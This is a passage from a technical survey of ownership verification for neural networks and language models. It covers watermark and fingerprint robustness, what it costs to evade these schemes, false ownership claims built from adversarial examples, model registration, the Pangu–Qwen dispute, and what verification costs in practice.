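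The test itself is quick. Computing the threshold took a thousandth of a second and verification took about 22 seconds, both for a network with 15 million parameters and for one with 25.6 million. Four other methods took 73 to 83 seconds for the smaller network and 180 to 189 seconds for the larger.

### The cost of evasion

No scheme can withstand unlimited modification. If a thief trains a stolen model on new data for a day, the result is a fine-tuned copy. With enough further training, the starting weights may no longer have any detectable influence, and the thief has in effect trained a new model. In the extreme case, the thief deletes the stolen weights and trains a new model from random ones. A test that flagged this model would also have to flag models built by people who never stole anything.

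Robustness is therefore best stated as a cost. Let S be the cost of obtaining the stolen model, H the cost of the cheapest way to hide its origin, and B the cost of honestly building a model as good as the one the thief ends up with. Leaving aside the risk of punishment, theft saves money only if

S + H < B.

Suppose a model costs $10 million to obtain honestly and $100,000 to steal. If hiding the theft costs another $50,000, the thief still saves 98.5% of the honest price. If hiding it requires $9.9 million of retraining, the thief saves nothing, so the scheme works even though evasion is possible.

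B has to refer to the model after the evasion, because a damaged model is cheaper to replace. In Zhang and colleagues' harder test, the disguised classifier was right 31.7% of the time, while a simple network with two convolutional layers that they trained for the same task reached 80.3%. Nobody would steal and disguise a model only to get a worse result than that. The attacks by Nasery and colleagues are much more worrying for owners. Most of them require no retraining and leave the model nearly as useful as before, so H is tiny compared with the cost of training a large language model. But even a small loss of quality can reduce B sharply if a free open model performs as well as the disguised one.

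A successful attack puts an upper limit on H. We can't infer a lower limit from a failed attack, because the thief will use the cheapest method, which may not be the one researchers tried. In Zeng and colleagues' test, for example, training away the similarity of the raw weights ruined the model, but rearranging the weights costs almost nothing. HuRef defends against rearrangement, but a thief could still distil the stolen model into a network with new weights. The cost of distillation is therefore an upper limit on H for every fingerprint based only on the weights.

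## False claims by a dishonest accuser

A company might falsely claim to own a competitor's model to win damages or force the model off the market. The honest developer would then have to explain a match that the accuser had manufactured. Liu and colleagues argue that a scheme open to such claims is useless for settling legal ownership, however well it detects stolen models.

### Manufacturing a match

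Suppose Ana trains, watermarks and publishes a model, and Ben wants to claim it as his. Ben can add a second watermark by fine-tuning a copy to give chosen answers to his own trigger inputs. Anyone who tests that copy will find both watermarks, and the watermarks alone don't show whose came first.

Ben can also claim to have found a watermark that nobody embedded. In the design by Uchida and colleagues, the owner reads each bit by multiplying the weights by one column of a secret key and taking the sign of the sum. For example, with weights 2, −1 and 3 and the column 1, 1, −1, the sum is −2, so the bit is 0. If Ben wants a 1, he reverses the signs in the column and gets +2. He can do this for every bit and present the result as his secret key without having modified the model. NeuralMark prevents this because its watermark is a hash of the key, so changing the key also changes the bits it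 has to produce.

Both tricks start from Ana's finished model, but Ben could also prepare his evidence before she has built anything. If he can construct inputs that most good models for a task will answer in the same unusual way, he can register them and wait for a competitor to appear.

### Registration

Waheed and colleagues want every owner to register a model before deploying it. The owner computes a commitment, such as a cryptographic hash of the weights, which is a short string that identifies the weights without disclosing them. The owner then obtains a secure timestamp for the commitment by adding it to a blockchain, using a public timestamping service or having the verifier sign it with the date.

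In a dispute, both sides submit their commitments and timestamps. The verifier then works through three steps before running the ownership test:

1. Check that each model agrees with its commitment and timestamp.
2. Reject the claim unless the accuser's timestamp is the earlier one.
3. Check that both models are well formed, with no non-standard layers.

If Ana registers her model on 1 March and publishes it on 2 March, Ben cannot add a watermark to it or search its weights for a key that would support his claim before 2 March, so any claim he bases on her weights will be dated later than hers. Liu and colleagues also include the accuser's identity and test inputs in the commitment, so Ben cannot register a model early and invent the evidence afterwards.

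The dates protect Ana only if she registered before anyone else had her weights. An employee who copied them in February and registered them first would have the earlier timestamp. If she never registered, Ben can query her finished model and tailor his evidence to it. Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a registered timestamp when they wrote their paper.

A timestamp also does not protect against evidence that is older than the model it matches. Registration stops dishonest accusers, as Waheed and colleagues say, but only those who need to see the other model before creating their evidence.

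### How Liu and colleagues made false claims

Liu and colleagues used adversarial examples to prepare evidence for false ownership claims. A dishonest accuser needs pictures that also fool independent models, although such pictures are a nuisance for an honest owner.

The accuser trains a model F_A and several independent helper models F₁ to F_m. For each picture x and chosen wrong label t, the accuser adjusts the pixels to minimise

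L(F_A(x), t) + (1/m) Σ L(Fᵢ(x), t),

where L is small when a model gives the label t. A picture that fools all these models will probably fool one that somebody else builds later. The accuser registers the pictures as a trigger set, together with F_A. The judge finds that they match both F_A and the competitor's model and that the accuser's timestamp is earlier, so the claim succeeds.

All 16 schemes in the survey, 11 watermarks and five fingerprints, rely on a trigger set that the accuser supplies. The judge sees only the finished set, so a dishonest accuser only has to depart from the prescribed way of making it. For a watermark, the accuser can alter pictures instead of training the model on them. For the conferrable examples of Lukas and colleagues, the accuser leaves out the part of the search that makes the pictures fail on independent models.

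Liu and colleagues tested six of the schemes on CIFAR-10, on ten categories from ImageNet and on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises features of faces. They used 100 triggers and several thresholds for the required match. The table covers two of these thresholds, the midpoint between the scores of independent and stolen models and a stricter one equal to the lowest score of a stolen model. In the CIFAR-10 results shown, the accuser's model and the innocent model had different architectures and shared no training images.

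| Scheme | CIFAR-10: midpoint / strict threshold | CIFAR-10: false claim | Rekognition: midpoint / strict threshold | Rekognition: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi (random wrong labels) | 29.0 / 48.0 | 94.3 | 42.4 / 59.0 | 68.4 |
| EWE (marks entangled with ordinary data) | 32.9 / 64.0 | 69.3 | 2.9 / 2.0 | 68.0 |
| Blind watermark (inconspicuous triggers) | 61.5 / 100.0 | 94.3 | 55.5 / 56.0 | 68.4 |
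| DAWN (altered answers to some customers) | 38.5 / 76.0 | 69.3 | 26.0 / 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Conferrable examples | 57.5 / 87.0 | 94.3 | 28.5 / 36.0 | 68.4 |
| Dataset inference | 81.4 / 72.8 | 100.0 | 14.1 / 8.2 | 99.9 |

The figures are percentages of matching triggers, except for dataset inference, where they are a normalised measure of the difference between two groups of images.

Every false claim passed the midpoint threshold, including those against Amazon, whose training data and architecture Liu and colleagues did not know. They say that only the blind watermark resisted false claims at the strict threshold, but their figures show that DAWN also did in this CIFAR-10 test, with a match of 69.3%, below the required 76%.

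Some of the successes are weak evidence of the attack's strength because the scheme already failed with an honest accuser. On CIFAR-10, dataset inference gave independent models scores of up to 90% with honest evidence, higher than those of stolen models. EWE also failed to separate stolen from independent models on faces. The results for Adi's watermark, DAWN and the conferrable examples are more worrying because these schemes did separate the two groups when the accuser was honest.

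The attack takes little computation. On one graphics processor, making the CIFAR-10 triggers took about 14 minutes and training ten helper models took about three hours. The accuser can then use the same triggers against any number of later models. The accuser's own model doesn't have to be highly accurate. One with 75% accuracy was enough to pass every midpoint threshold against a CIFAR-10 model with 86.3% accuracy.

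The accuser needs data similar to the competitor's, which may protect models trained on rare or private data. The experiments cover only image classifiers, but language models may have a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues stopped strengthening their prompt prefixes early to avoid influencing independent models, but a dishonest accuser would continue strengthening them.

### Checking or choosing the evidence

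A judge can guard against false claims by running the accuser's triggers on several independent models and rejecting the claim if those models match too. An accuser who brings many disputes could learn how the judge's models behave and design triggers that they won't match, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them.

A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the prescribed procedure is less promising. With a watermark, the accuser can choose adversarial pictures before the part covered by the proof begins. With a fingerprint, the accuser could manipulate their model instead of the pictures, so the proof would have to cover the model's training. Liu and colleagues consider this to require far too much computation.

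Having the judge create the triggers is safer. For a watermark, the judge would have to do this before each model's release, even though most models never end up in a dispute. For a fingerprint, the judge can wait until there is an accusation, so the owner only has to register the model. GrOVe works this way, and Waheed and colleagues call it immune to manufactured fingerprints. But the accuser still supplies the protected model, and Waheed and colleagues did not test GrOVe with one built to resemble competing models.

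Honest developers could also train their models to resist adversarial examples. In a CIFAR-10 test, this reduced the false match from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the midpoint threshold for Adi's watermark. Accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training generally takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training, and it places the burden on developers who have done nothing wrong.

### FIT-Print: a target fixed in advance

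*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different trick against fingerprints that compare two models' outputs. The accuser alters pictures to make them so easy that every competent model classifies them correctly with high confidence, which makes even unrelated models' outputs similar. This worked best against a fingerprint called ModelDiff. On dog photographs, the distance between the protected model and independent ones fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for models derived from it. With another fingerprint, Zest, the independent models moved closer to the protected model but remained further away than the average derived model.

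According to the FIT-Print paper, a dishonest accuser can make false claims because they are free to use whatever outputs the test pictures happen to produce. In FIT-Print, the owner instead registers a target, by default a 16 × 16 black-and-white image of a file and a pen, and searches for test pictures that make the protected model's outputs reproduce it, without changing the model.

One version, FIT-ModelDiff, gets each of the 256 bits from a picture xᵢ and a slightly altered copy xᵢ + rᵢ. It compares the probabilities that the model M assigns to the possible labels:

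vᵢ = cos(M(xᵢ + rᵢ), M(xᵢ)) − cos(π/8).

Since cos(π/8) is about 0.924, the bit is +1 if the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same and −1 otherwise. The owner adjusts the alterations until the bits match the target on the protected model and on several known derivatives. Another version, FIT-LIME, covers parts of a picture and measures how much each part affects the model's uncertainty.

The verifier declares a match if less than 31.6% of the bits are wrong. If each bit were an independent coin toss, the probability of a false match would be at most one in a billion. In the experiments, both versions recognised all 48 derived models, including fine-tuned, pruned and extracted ones, and flagged none of 144 comparisons with independent models. IPGuard, an older fingerprint, flagged 30.6% of the same comparisons. The 144 comparisons involve only four original models and their derivatives,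 so the true false positive rate is less certain than it would be with 144 unrelated comparisons.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a dishonest accuser by including independent models in the search for suitable pictures. The error rates on other independent models stayed above the threshold. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge they have no formal proof. The one-in-a-billion figure also doesn't apply to pictures chosen to deceive.

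The formula for FIT-ModelDiff allows a simpler attack that this experiment did not cover. An accuser could submit the same picture twice for every +1 and pictures of two different objects for every −1. Almost any competent classifier would then produce the target. The verifier could prevent this by requiring each pair to be a picture and a slightly altered copy. But Liu and colleagues' small alterations changed the answers of most independent models they tried, so an accuser might still use such alterations to get the −1 bits. Fixing the target in advance therefore helps only if the verifier also restricts the pictures.

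### Pangu and Qwen: what a match proves to outsiders

Accusations also arise outside formal procedures. Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group called HonestAGI posted the paper in which Yoon and colleagues claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper lists six authors but no university or employer. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, reported that the person behind the post claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The Decoder reported that the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

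Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had developed the model independently and trained it on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models".

The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, and the lab did not deny this. The lab said that the code for some basic components drew on open-source work, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. As with Llama3-V, a model can share code with another model and still have newly trained weights.

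The main evidence that Pangu's weights were copied from Qwen is a 0.927 correlation between the two models' parameter distributions, which the accusers found with a method that did very well in LeaFBench. But Yoon and colleagues also cite Pangu as proof that their fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount Huawei reported. That reasoning is circular because it assumes that Pangu started from Qwen.

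*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied HonestAGI's method to models with known histories. Nine pairs, each consisting of a base model and a further-trained version of it, all scored 0.999 or 1.000. Scores for unrelated models overlapped with scores for different-sized models from the same series, even around 0.92. The paper rescaled its scores, so that figure is not directly comparable with HonestAGI's 0.927. The nine further-trained models had also changed far less than Pangu would have if the accusation were true, so a score below 1 does not clear Huawei.

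Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, offer a test better suited to this dispute. Their method, MDIR, takes the tokens that two models have in common and finds the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. Related models should need almost no rotation, or only a reordering of the coordinates. If c measures how closely the rotation resembles the best reordering and n is the length of an embedding, the p-value is approximately

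n! × exp(−c²/2).

The factor n! allows for the number of reorderings that the method could have chosen from.

Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's, and Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei replaced some of the embeddings. Zhang and Goldstein tested a more drastic replacement by discarding all of a small Qwen model's embeddings and training it with a different tokenizer. After 1.64 billion tokens, the test found no significant match. After 3.28 billion, c was 179.6 and n was 896, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. Models trained on the same data from different random starts showed no significant match, so similar training data should not produce a false positive.

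The MDIR paper included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models but classed it as "of unclear origin", and it states that MDIR "is not designed to make direct accusations against any entity". However, the LeaFBench survey reports that the MDIR study linked an unnamed model, presumably Pangu, to Qwen2.5.

The evidence makes a shared origin plausible but doesn't establish it. If the weights are related, Qwen must be the source, because Alibaba published the Qwen2.5 weights in September 2024, which gave them a public timestamp.

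Huawei could support its denial with copies of the model saved during training. Jia and colleagues formalized this idea as proof-of-learning, in which a judge repeats parts of the training using the saved copies and the training data. However, Liu and colleagues cite later work showing that a forger can produce a convincing training record with fewer resources than the original training took. Outsiders could still use the saved copies to check when the resemblance to Qwen first appeared.

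### Who could act as verifier

Registering models and judging disputes are separate jobs. A timestamping service handles only commitments, so it does not need access to the models. A judge needs technical expertise, enough computing power to build comparison models, and some form of access to both sides' models. Shao and colleagues suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could do both jobs, but acknowledge that no suitable registry exists yet.

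Waheed and colleagues expect owners to register because it protects them against theft, and because regulators or insurers may one day require it. Registration also protects innocent developers, since it limits a dishonest accuser to evidence prepared in advance. But each update changes the weights and needs a new commitment, and small developers may not bother. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the judge compares dates only if the suspect model has one, so the comparison doesn't protect an honest developer who never registered.

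Waheed and colleagues mention combining zero-knowledge proofs with oblivious inference for owners who refuse to hand over their weights. As in HuRef, the responder proves that the outputs came from the committed weights. Oblivious inference hides the verifier's inputs from the responder, so the responder can't recognise the test and prepare special answers. These techniques require much more computation than running the model normally.

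The alternative is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Both sides could check which program it will run and then load their encrypted models into it, and the program would release only the verdict. This requires them to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program.

Neither method prevents a responder from registering a legitimate model while serving customers with a stolen one. To detect this, the verifier also has to send the same inputs to the registered model and the public service and compare the answers. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random will not give identical answers each time, so the verifier would need to compare many responses statistically.

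## Efficiency: what verification costs and who pays

Judging an ownership dispute takes computing power and expertise, and so does much of the work that comes before it. Different parties pay for different parts:

| Cost | How often it arises | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the evidence, for example by searching for test prompts or training in a watermark | Once per protected model | Owner |
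| Training auxiliary models of known origin for comparison | Once per protected model | Owner, or the verifier in schemes such as GrOVe |
| Measuring or querying a suspect model | Once per suspect | Whoever runs the test |
| Resolving a dispute | Once per contested match | Verifier, accuser and responder |

Leaving disputes aside, the total cost of testing n suspects is

C = F + nV,

where F is the set-up cost (the first two rows) and V is the cost per suspect. The average cost per suspect is F/n + V, so an expensive set-up matters much more to an owner with one suspect than to an owner with a thousand.

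When the owner pays F also matters, because the owner must watermark every model before release, while most fingerprints can wait for an accusation. If one model in a hundred is ever disputed, a fingerprint that costs ten times as much to prepare as a watermark will cost the owner a tenth as much in the long run.

### Spreading the set-up cost

Shao and colleagues timed the eight fingerprinting methods in LeaFBench on four models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, using two Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards. PDF compares how widely the weights are spread in each layer, and REEF compares internal representations. Each took less than 50 seconds, while TRAP took nearly 11,000 seconds (about three hours), even with its shortened search.

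Most of that time goes into searching for prompts that make the protected model give a chosen answer. Once the owner has the prompts, they can send them to any number of suspects. The published times are totals, so comparing the methods on more suspects requires an assumption about how the time divides. Suppose TRAP takes 10,800 seconds to prepare and 50 seconds per suspect, which makes 11,000 seconds for four suspects, and PDF takes 12 seconds per suspect with no set-up:

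| Suspects | TRAP, total seconds | TRAP, seconds per suspect | PDF, seconds per suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,850 | 10,850 | 12 |
| 4 | 11,000 | 2,750 | 12 |
| 100 | 15,800 | 158 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 60,800 | 61 | 12 |

TRAP takes about 230 times as long as PDF to check four suspects and about five times as long to check a thousand. The exact ratios depend on the assumed split between preparation and testing, but TRAP's relative disadvantage will shrink with reuse as long as preparation takes most of the time.

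If a responder learns the prompts in a dispute and blocks them, the owner has to pay for another search.

Shao and colleagues think that computing requirements like TRAP's may be a major barrier to practical use. This seems too pessimistic for a single owner, because three hours on two consumer graphics cards is trivial next to the computation needed to train a large language model. Running time is a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to prepare fingerprints for 500 models, which would take the same two cards about nine weeks. TRAP's low detection rate is a more serious weakness than its running time.

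PDF and REEF also require the tester to obtain the suspect model's weights. A model with 7 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes, and downloading it may take longer than running the test.

### Training auxiliary models

Schemes that need auxiliary models can take much longer to set up. Preparing GrOVe took eight to twelve times as long as training the protected model. Jiang and colleagues report a smaller multiple for their test, which checks how well an image generator reconstructs its owner's secret training images. The verifier trains 50 networks to set the test's thresholds, and each takes about two hours on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre processor. Training all 50 takes about 100 hours, compared with about 34 hours for the protected model.

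Testing a suspect model then takes about 11 minutes. Scoring the 5,000 secret images takes ten minutes, the networks' predictions take less than one, and the final statistics take under a second. Including setup, a single test takes just over 100 hours of computing, while 1,000 tests would take about 283 hours, or 17 minutes each.

A verifier with 50 processors could finish the preparation in about two hours, because the networks train independently, but the total computing would be the same. Jiang and colleagues found that the predictions became much steadier as the number of networks rose to 20, and improved more slowly up to 50, so a verifier who accepted slightly noisier thresholds could train only 20 and save 60 hours of computing. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate set of networks for each protected model, so a verifier who serves many owners would have to repeat the preparation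 many times.

*LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the number of auxiliary models. It starts from MetaV, an earlier method that learns a set of test inputs together with one neural network that judges all of a suspect model's answers. MetaV needs many derived and independent models to learn from. With only a few, it tends to learn their peculiarities and misjudge new models.

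LiteGuard gets more examples out of each training run by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. It also gives each test input x its own very small classifier. If the suspect M returns the output y = M(x), the classifier's score is

v(y) = σ(⟨w, y⟩),

where w is a learned list of weights, ⟨w, y⟩ multiplies the matching entries of w and y and adds up the results, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The owner averages the scores for 100 test inputs and declares a match if the average exceeds a threshold. Each classifier trains separately, which leaves it fewer ways to memorise the examples.

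In predicting molecular properties, LiteGuard reached an AUC of 0.858 with two derived and two independent trained models. MetaV needed ten of each to reach 0.849. With five of each, LiteGuard reached 0.944, close to MetaV's result with 30. On a protein task, LiteGuard with one model of each kind did better than MetaV with ten.

The version that needs the least training uses the protected model as its only example of a derived model. The owner already has that model, so the only extra training is for one independent model. Yang, Geng and colleagues tested this version on five tasks, each with 91 derived and 100 independent models, and the AUC ranged from 0.803 to 0.977. But it could barely recognise distilled versions of the protein model, for which the AUC was 0.534.

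The saving also depends on having kept the checkpoints, because an owner who deleted them would have to train the protected model again. None of the five tasks involved a large language model. Even one extra training run for such a model would usually cost too much, so its owner would have to rely on independent models, and ideally checkpoints, that other developers have published.

### One-word answers

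An auditor who tests a commercial service pays for every query. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, kept this cost very low by asking for one-word answers to trivial requests, such as naming a random colour, city or number between 1 and 100. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. In repeated tests, Qwen3-Max always chose 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53.

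The full set has ten requests in four languages, which makes 40 questions. For each question, the auditor compares how often two models give each answer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

Here p and q are the two models' answer frequencies, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the answers are. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. For example, if one model always answers 42 and the other answers 42 and 47 equally often, the divergence is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31. The auditor averages the divergences over all the questions and accepts that the two models are the same if the average is low enough.

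Bruckner collected answers from 165 models through OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many providers' models. The whole collection cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects the right model as often as it accepts a wrong one, fell as the number of questions rose. The table assumes 15 repetitions of each question:

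| Questions | Queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 120 queries. Even 240 queries cost only a few cents for the expensive models and a small fraction of a cent for typical ones.

However, Bruckner's test helps a customer check whether a service is running the model it advertises, not who owns that model. It compares the service with a trusted copy, such as the developer's own. This is easier than detecting whether one model was derived from another, because an honest provider's model should match the trusted copy, whereas a stolen model may have been fine-tuned or merged with another. Even honest providers can run the same model differently, and the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880 when the reference answers came from a different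 provider.

The same answers contain some information about ancestry. For 59.5% of the models, the most similar other model belonged to the same family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. Cogito v2.1, which was built on DeepSeek V3, most resembled three DeepSeek models. But a Nemotron model that Nvidia derived from Llama 3.3 resembled Qwen models more than any Llama model. An owner could use the test to pick out suspect models for closer examination, but would miss derived models whose later training had changed their answers this much.

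Such a search might begin with a result like the one for Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. It was about as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model typically are to each other. Bruckner presents the anomalies as statistical findings that may have innocent explanations. The Qwen weights are public, so a shared origin would not by itself mean that anyone had broken a rule.

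### Proof of learning

A match usually leads to further costs. Yang, Geng and colleagues note that it may require more queries, other kinds of evidence or a third-party ruling, so an innocent responder can incur large costs even if the final verdict is correct.

Each side could support its case with proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves the weights after every k training steps and records which data each step used. The verifier picks the Q largest changes between saved copies in each epoch (one pass through the training data), repeats the k steps that produced each change, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. They will not match exactly because small differences in hardware and software affect the arithmetic.

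If an epoch has S steps, the verifier repeats this share of the training:

Qk / S

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps each (S = 390). If a developer saves the weights once per epoch, k = 390, so checking even one change per epoch means repeating the entire training run. Saving the weights every 39 steps reduces the repeated training to 10% of the run, but the developer then has to store 2,000 copies of the model instead of 200.

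*PoLO* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) says that this kind of verification costs nearly as much as training the model. That is true when developers save one copy of the model per epoch, but they can lower the cost by using more storage. Repeating even a small share of the training can be expensive for a large model, since 1% of a $50 million training run would cost about $500,000.

The verifier also needs the training data for the repeated steps. By Jia and colleagues' formula, the expected share of the dataset that the verifier sees over E epochs is

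1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ.

If a verifier checks 10% of the steps in each of 200 training epochs, the developer would have to disclose more than 99.9999% of the training data to prove their case. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists making proof of learning scalable and resistant to forgery as open problems.

PoLO replaces the repeated training with a chain of watermarks. The developer divides training into stages and, in each stage, adds a watermark calculated from a hash of the previous stage's weights. The verifier reads the watermarks from the saved copies and checks that each follows from the one before, without seeing any training data. Deng and colleagues report that this check takes 1.5% to 10% as much computation as traditional proof of learning. Forging a proof took 1.1 to 4 times the resources needed to produce an honest one.

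The lower figure leaves a small margin, since a forger who became slightly more efficient could do the work for less than an honest developer. The method also changes the model's weights, and the developer has to adopt it before training. Its economic argument assumes that marketplaces refuse models without a valid watermark, so a thief who sells access elsewhere doesn't need to forge one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

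PoLO's verifier still receives saved copies of the weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training would keep the weights private too, but would require far more computation. Deng and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes and hundreds of gigabytes of memory to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run had 78,000 steps, and proving that many one after another at the same rate would take more than two years. The existing systems also require the developer to fix the number of steps in advance, so they are unsuitable for models that receive further training.

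Most ownership tests only need a proof that certain measurements or outputs came from the registered weights. This takes far less computation than a proof of training, but the amount still depends on how many times the test runs the model. Targeted counterfactual fingerprinting uses 20 prompts with one-letter answers, whereas Jiang and colleagues' test runs the model 250,000 times, on 5,000 images at 50 noise levels each. If each run took one second to prove, the first test would take 20 seconds and the second nearly three days.

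The party that produces the proof does most of this work, since these systems aim to make checking quick. In a dispute, that party may be an innocent responder who wants to keep a model confidential. Liu and colleagues suggest charging for disputes, which could help if the verifier used the accuser's fee to reimburse responders who are cleared.

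## Conflicts between the requirements, and how to judge a scheme

Improving a scheme on one requirement often means weakening it on another. Before relying on a scheme's verdict, an owner or a court needs to know what its designers gained, what they gave up, and who is worse off as a result.

### Robustness against uniqueness

An owner can fingerprint an image classifier with adversarial examples, recording the wrong label that each altered picture receives. If a picture lies just across the decision boundary, few other models will make the same mistake, but a little fine-tuning may move the boundary past it. Pushing the picture further across makes the label more likely to survive fine-tuning, but also makes independent models more likely to return it.

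Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, express this conflict as a pair of limits. Their scheme, AnaFP, starts with a training picture x that the protected model labels with high confidence. It finds the smallest change δ that alters the label and uses x + τδ as the fingerprint, where τ sets how far the picture goes past the boundary. The fingerprint is both robust and unique if

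1 + 2ε / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖).

Robustness sets the lower limit. A classifier calculates a raw score for each label and returns the highest-scoring one. If a thief's modifications can change any score by at most ε, the score of the fingerprint's label may fall by ε while the original label's score rises by ε, so the fingerprint's label needs a lead of more than 2ε. The constant c is the rate at which this lead grows with distance beyond the boundary.

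The upper limit concerns uniqueness. Independent models score the original picture's correct label at least m above any other label, and L is the fastest rate at which their scores change as the picture changes. A change below the limit is too small to erase this lead, so these models still return the correct label and don't match.

With invented values of 1 for ‖δ‖, 4 for c, 6 for m and 2 for L, the upper limit is 1.5. If ε is 0.5, the lower limit is 1.25 and the owner can choose any τ between the two. If a thief modifies the model more heavily and ε rises to 1.2, the lower limit becomes 1.6 and no τ meets both conditions.

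The limits are defined over every possible derived and independent model, so Yang and colleagues had to estimate them from six models of each kind. They tried several levels of caution about the independent models. At the two most cautious settings, no picture qualified as a fingerprint. At the next, 11 did, with an AUC of 0.848. The median values of m and L gave 56 fingerprints and an AUC of 0.957, while the loosest setting gave 1,158 and an AUC of 0.896.

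Throughout this experiment, ε stayed at its largest observed value, so only the uniqueness requirement was loosened. With median values, about half the independent reference models have a smaller lead than the formula assumes. The fingerprints still work fairly well in practice, but the formula no longer guarantees that an innocent developer's model won't match. The robustness guarantee is also approximate, because its proof assumes the lead grows linearly.

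In tests on 120 derived and 120 independent models per task, AnaFP's AUC ranged from 0.893 to 0.963 across four datasets, higher than any competing method's in the tests. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.979 for fine-tuned models but only 0.756 for distilled ones. At a threshold that caught 80% of the distilled models, AnaFP also flagged 22% of the independent ones, which is far too many to support an accusation.

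*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, instead places the picture near the point where the regions of all the labels meet. With ten labels, the owner might aim for a 40% probability on the chosen label and 6.7% on each of the others. No other label is then close to winning, although the picture isn't deep inside the chosen label's region. The owner also makes several slightly different copies of the picture with different target labels. Independent models tend to give all the copies the same label, so they rarely reproduce the pattern. *IrisFP* reports gains in both robustness and uniqueness, but the owner needs reference models of both kinds to select the best fingerprints, which adds to the work.

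### Robustness against utility

With watermarks, robustness can also conflict with the quality of the protected model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 1,024 perinucleus marks, each a natural question with an unusual but sensible answer, into Llama-3.1-8B. The marked model scored 58.0 on a set of benchmarks, and 97.1% of the marks survived further training on ordinary instructions. When they restrained the marking to keep the model closer to the original, the score rose to 61.1 but only 77% of the marks survived.

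Uniqueness also has a price in quality. The owner draws each answer at random from k words just outside the model's most likely choices. A larger k makes a coincidental match less likely, but it also allows stranger answers, which do more damage when the model learns them. If the draw stays secret, an unmarked model gives the chosen answer with a probability of at most 1/k. For M questions and a claim that requires more than m matches, the false positive rate is at most

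exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

The main experiments used k = 3. With 10 questions and m = 6, the bound is 24%, which is too high to be useful. With 100 questions and m = 60, it is less than one in a million. An owner can therefore compensate for ordinary-looking answers by asking more questions. Nasery and colleagues inserted 24,576 marks without a significant drop in performance, whereas an earlier design that paired natural questions with random answers seriously degraded performance beyond 256.

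### Strict against lenient matching

A verifier also has to decide what counts as a match. In their study of attacks, Nasery and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" with the expected answer "Paris". A strict rule requires the reply to begin with "Paris". A more lenient rule accepts "Paris" anywhere in the reply, as in "The capital of France is Paris".

In one experiment, a dishonest host defeated the strict rule every time by altering the model's replies, without making the model less useful. Under the lenient rule, the host either blocked fewer matches or lost more quality, although a refined attack defeated this rule too.

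A lenient matching rule makes false accusations against innocent developers more likely. Suppose the secret answer to a question about breakfast is "noodles". An unmarked model would seldom begin its reply with that word, but a long reply about breakfasts around the world could easily include it. If the chance of a coincidental match is 1% under the strict rule and 10% under the lenient one, a verifier who asks 20 questions and requires five matches has a false positive rate of about one in a million under the strict rule and 4.3% under the lenient one. The verifier would have to require 11 matches under the lenient rule to bring the rate back to about one in a million.

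The lenient rule is therefore better only if it recovers enough genuine matches to pass the higher threshold. The verifier also has to choose the rule before seeing the replies, because an accuser who chooses it afterwards can pick whichever one produces a match.

### Secrecy against public proof

An owner who reveals a mark's secret trigger to prove a claim lets other thieves block that trigger. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery and colleagues assume that each mark becomes public, and therefore useless, after one test. If each test uses 100 marks, a stock of 24,576 would last for 245 tests.

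A thief who weakens the signal makes the owner use up the stock faster. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) gives the number of queries needed as

N = 2(Z_α/2 + Z_β)² / d²,

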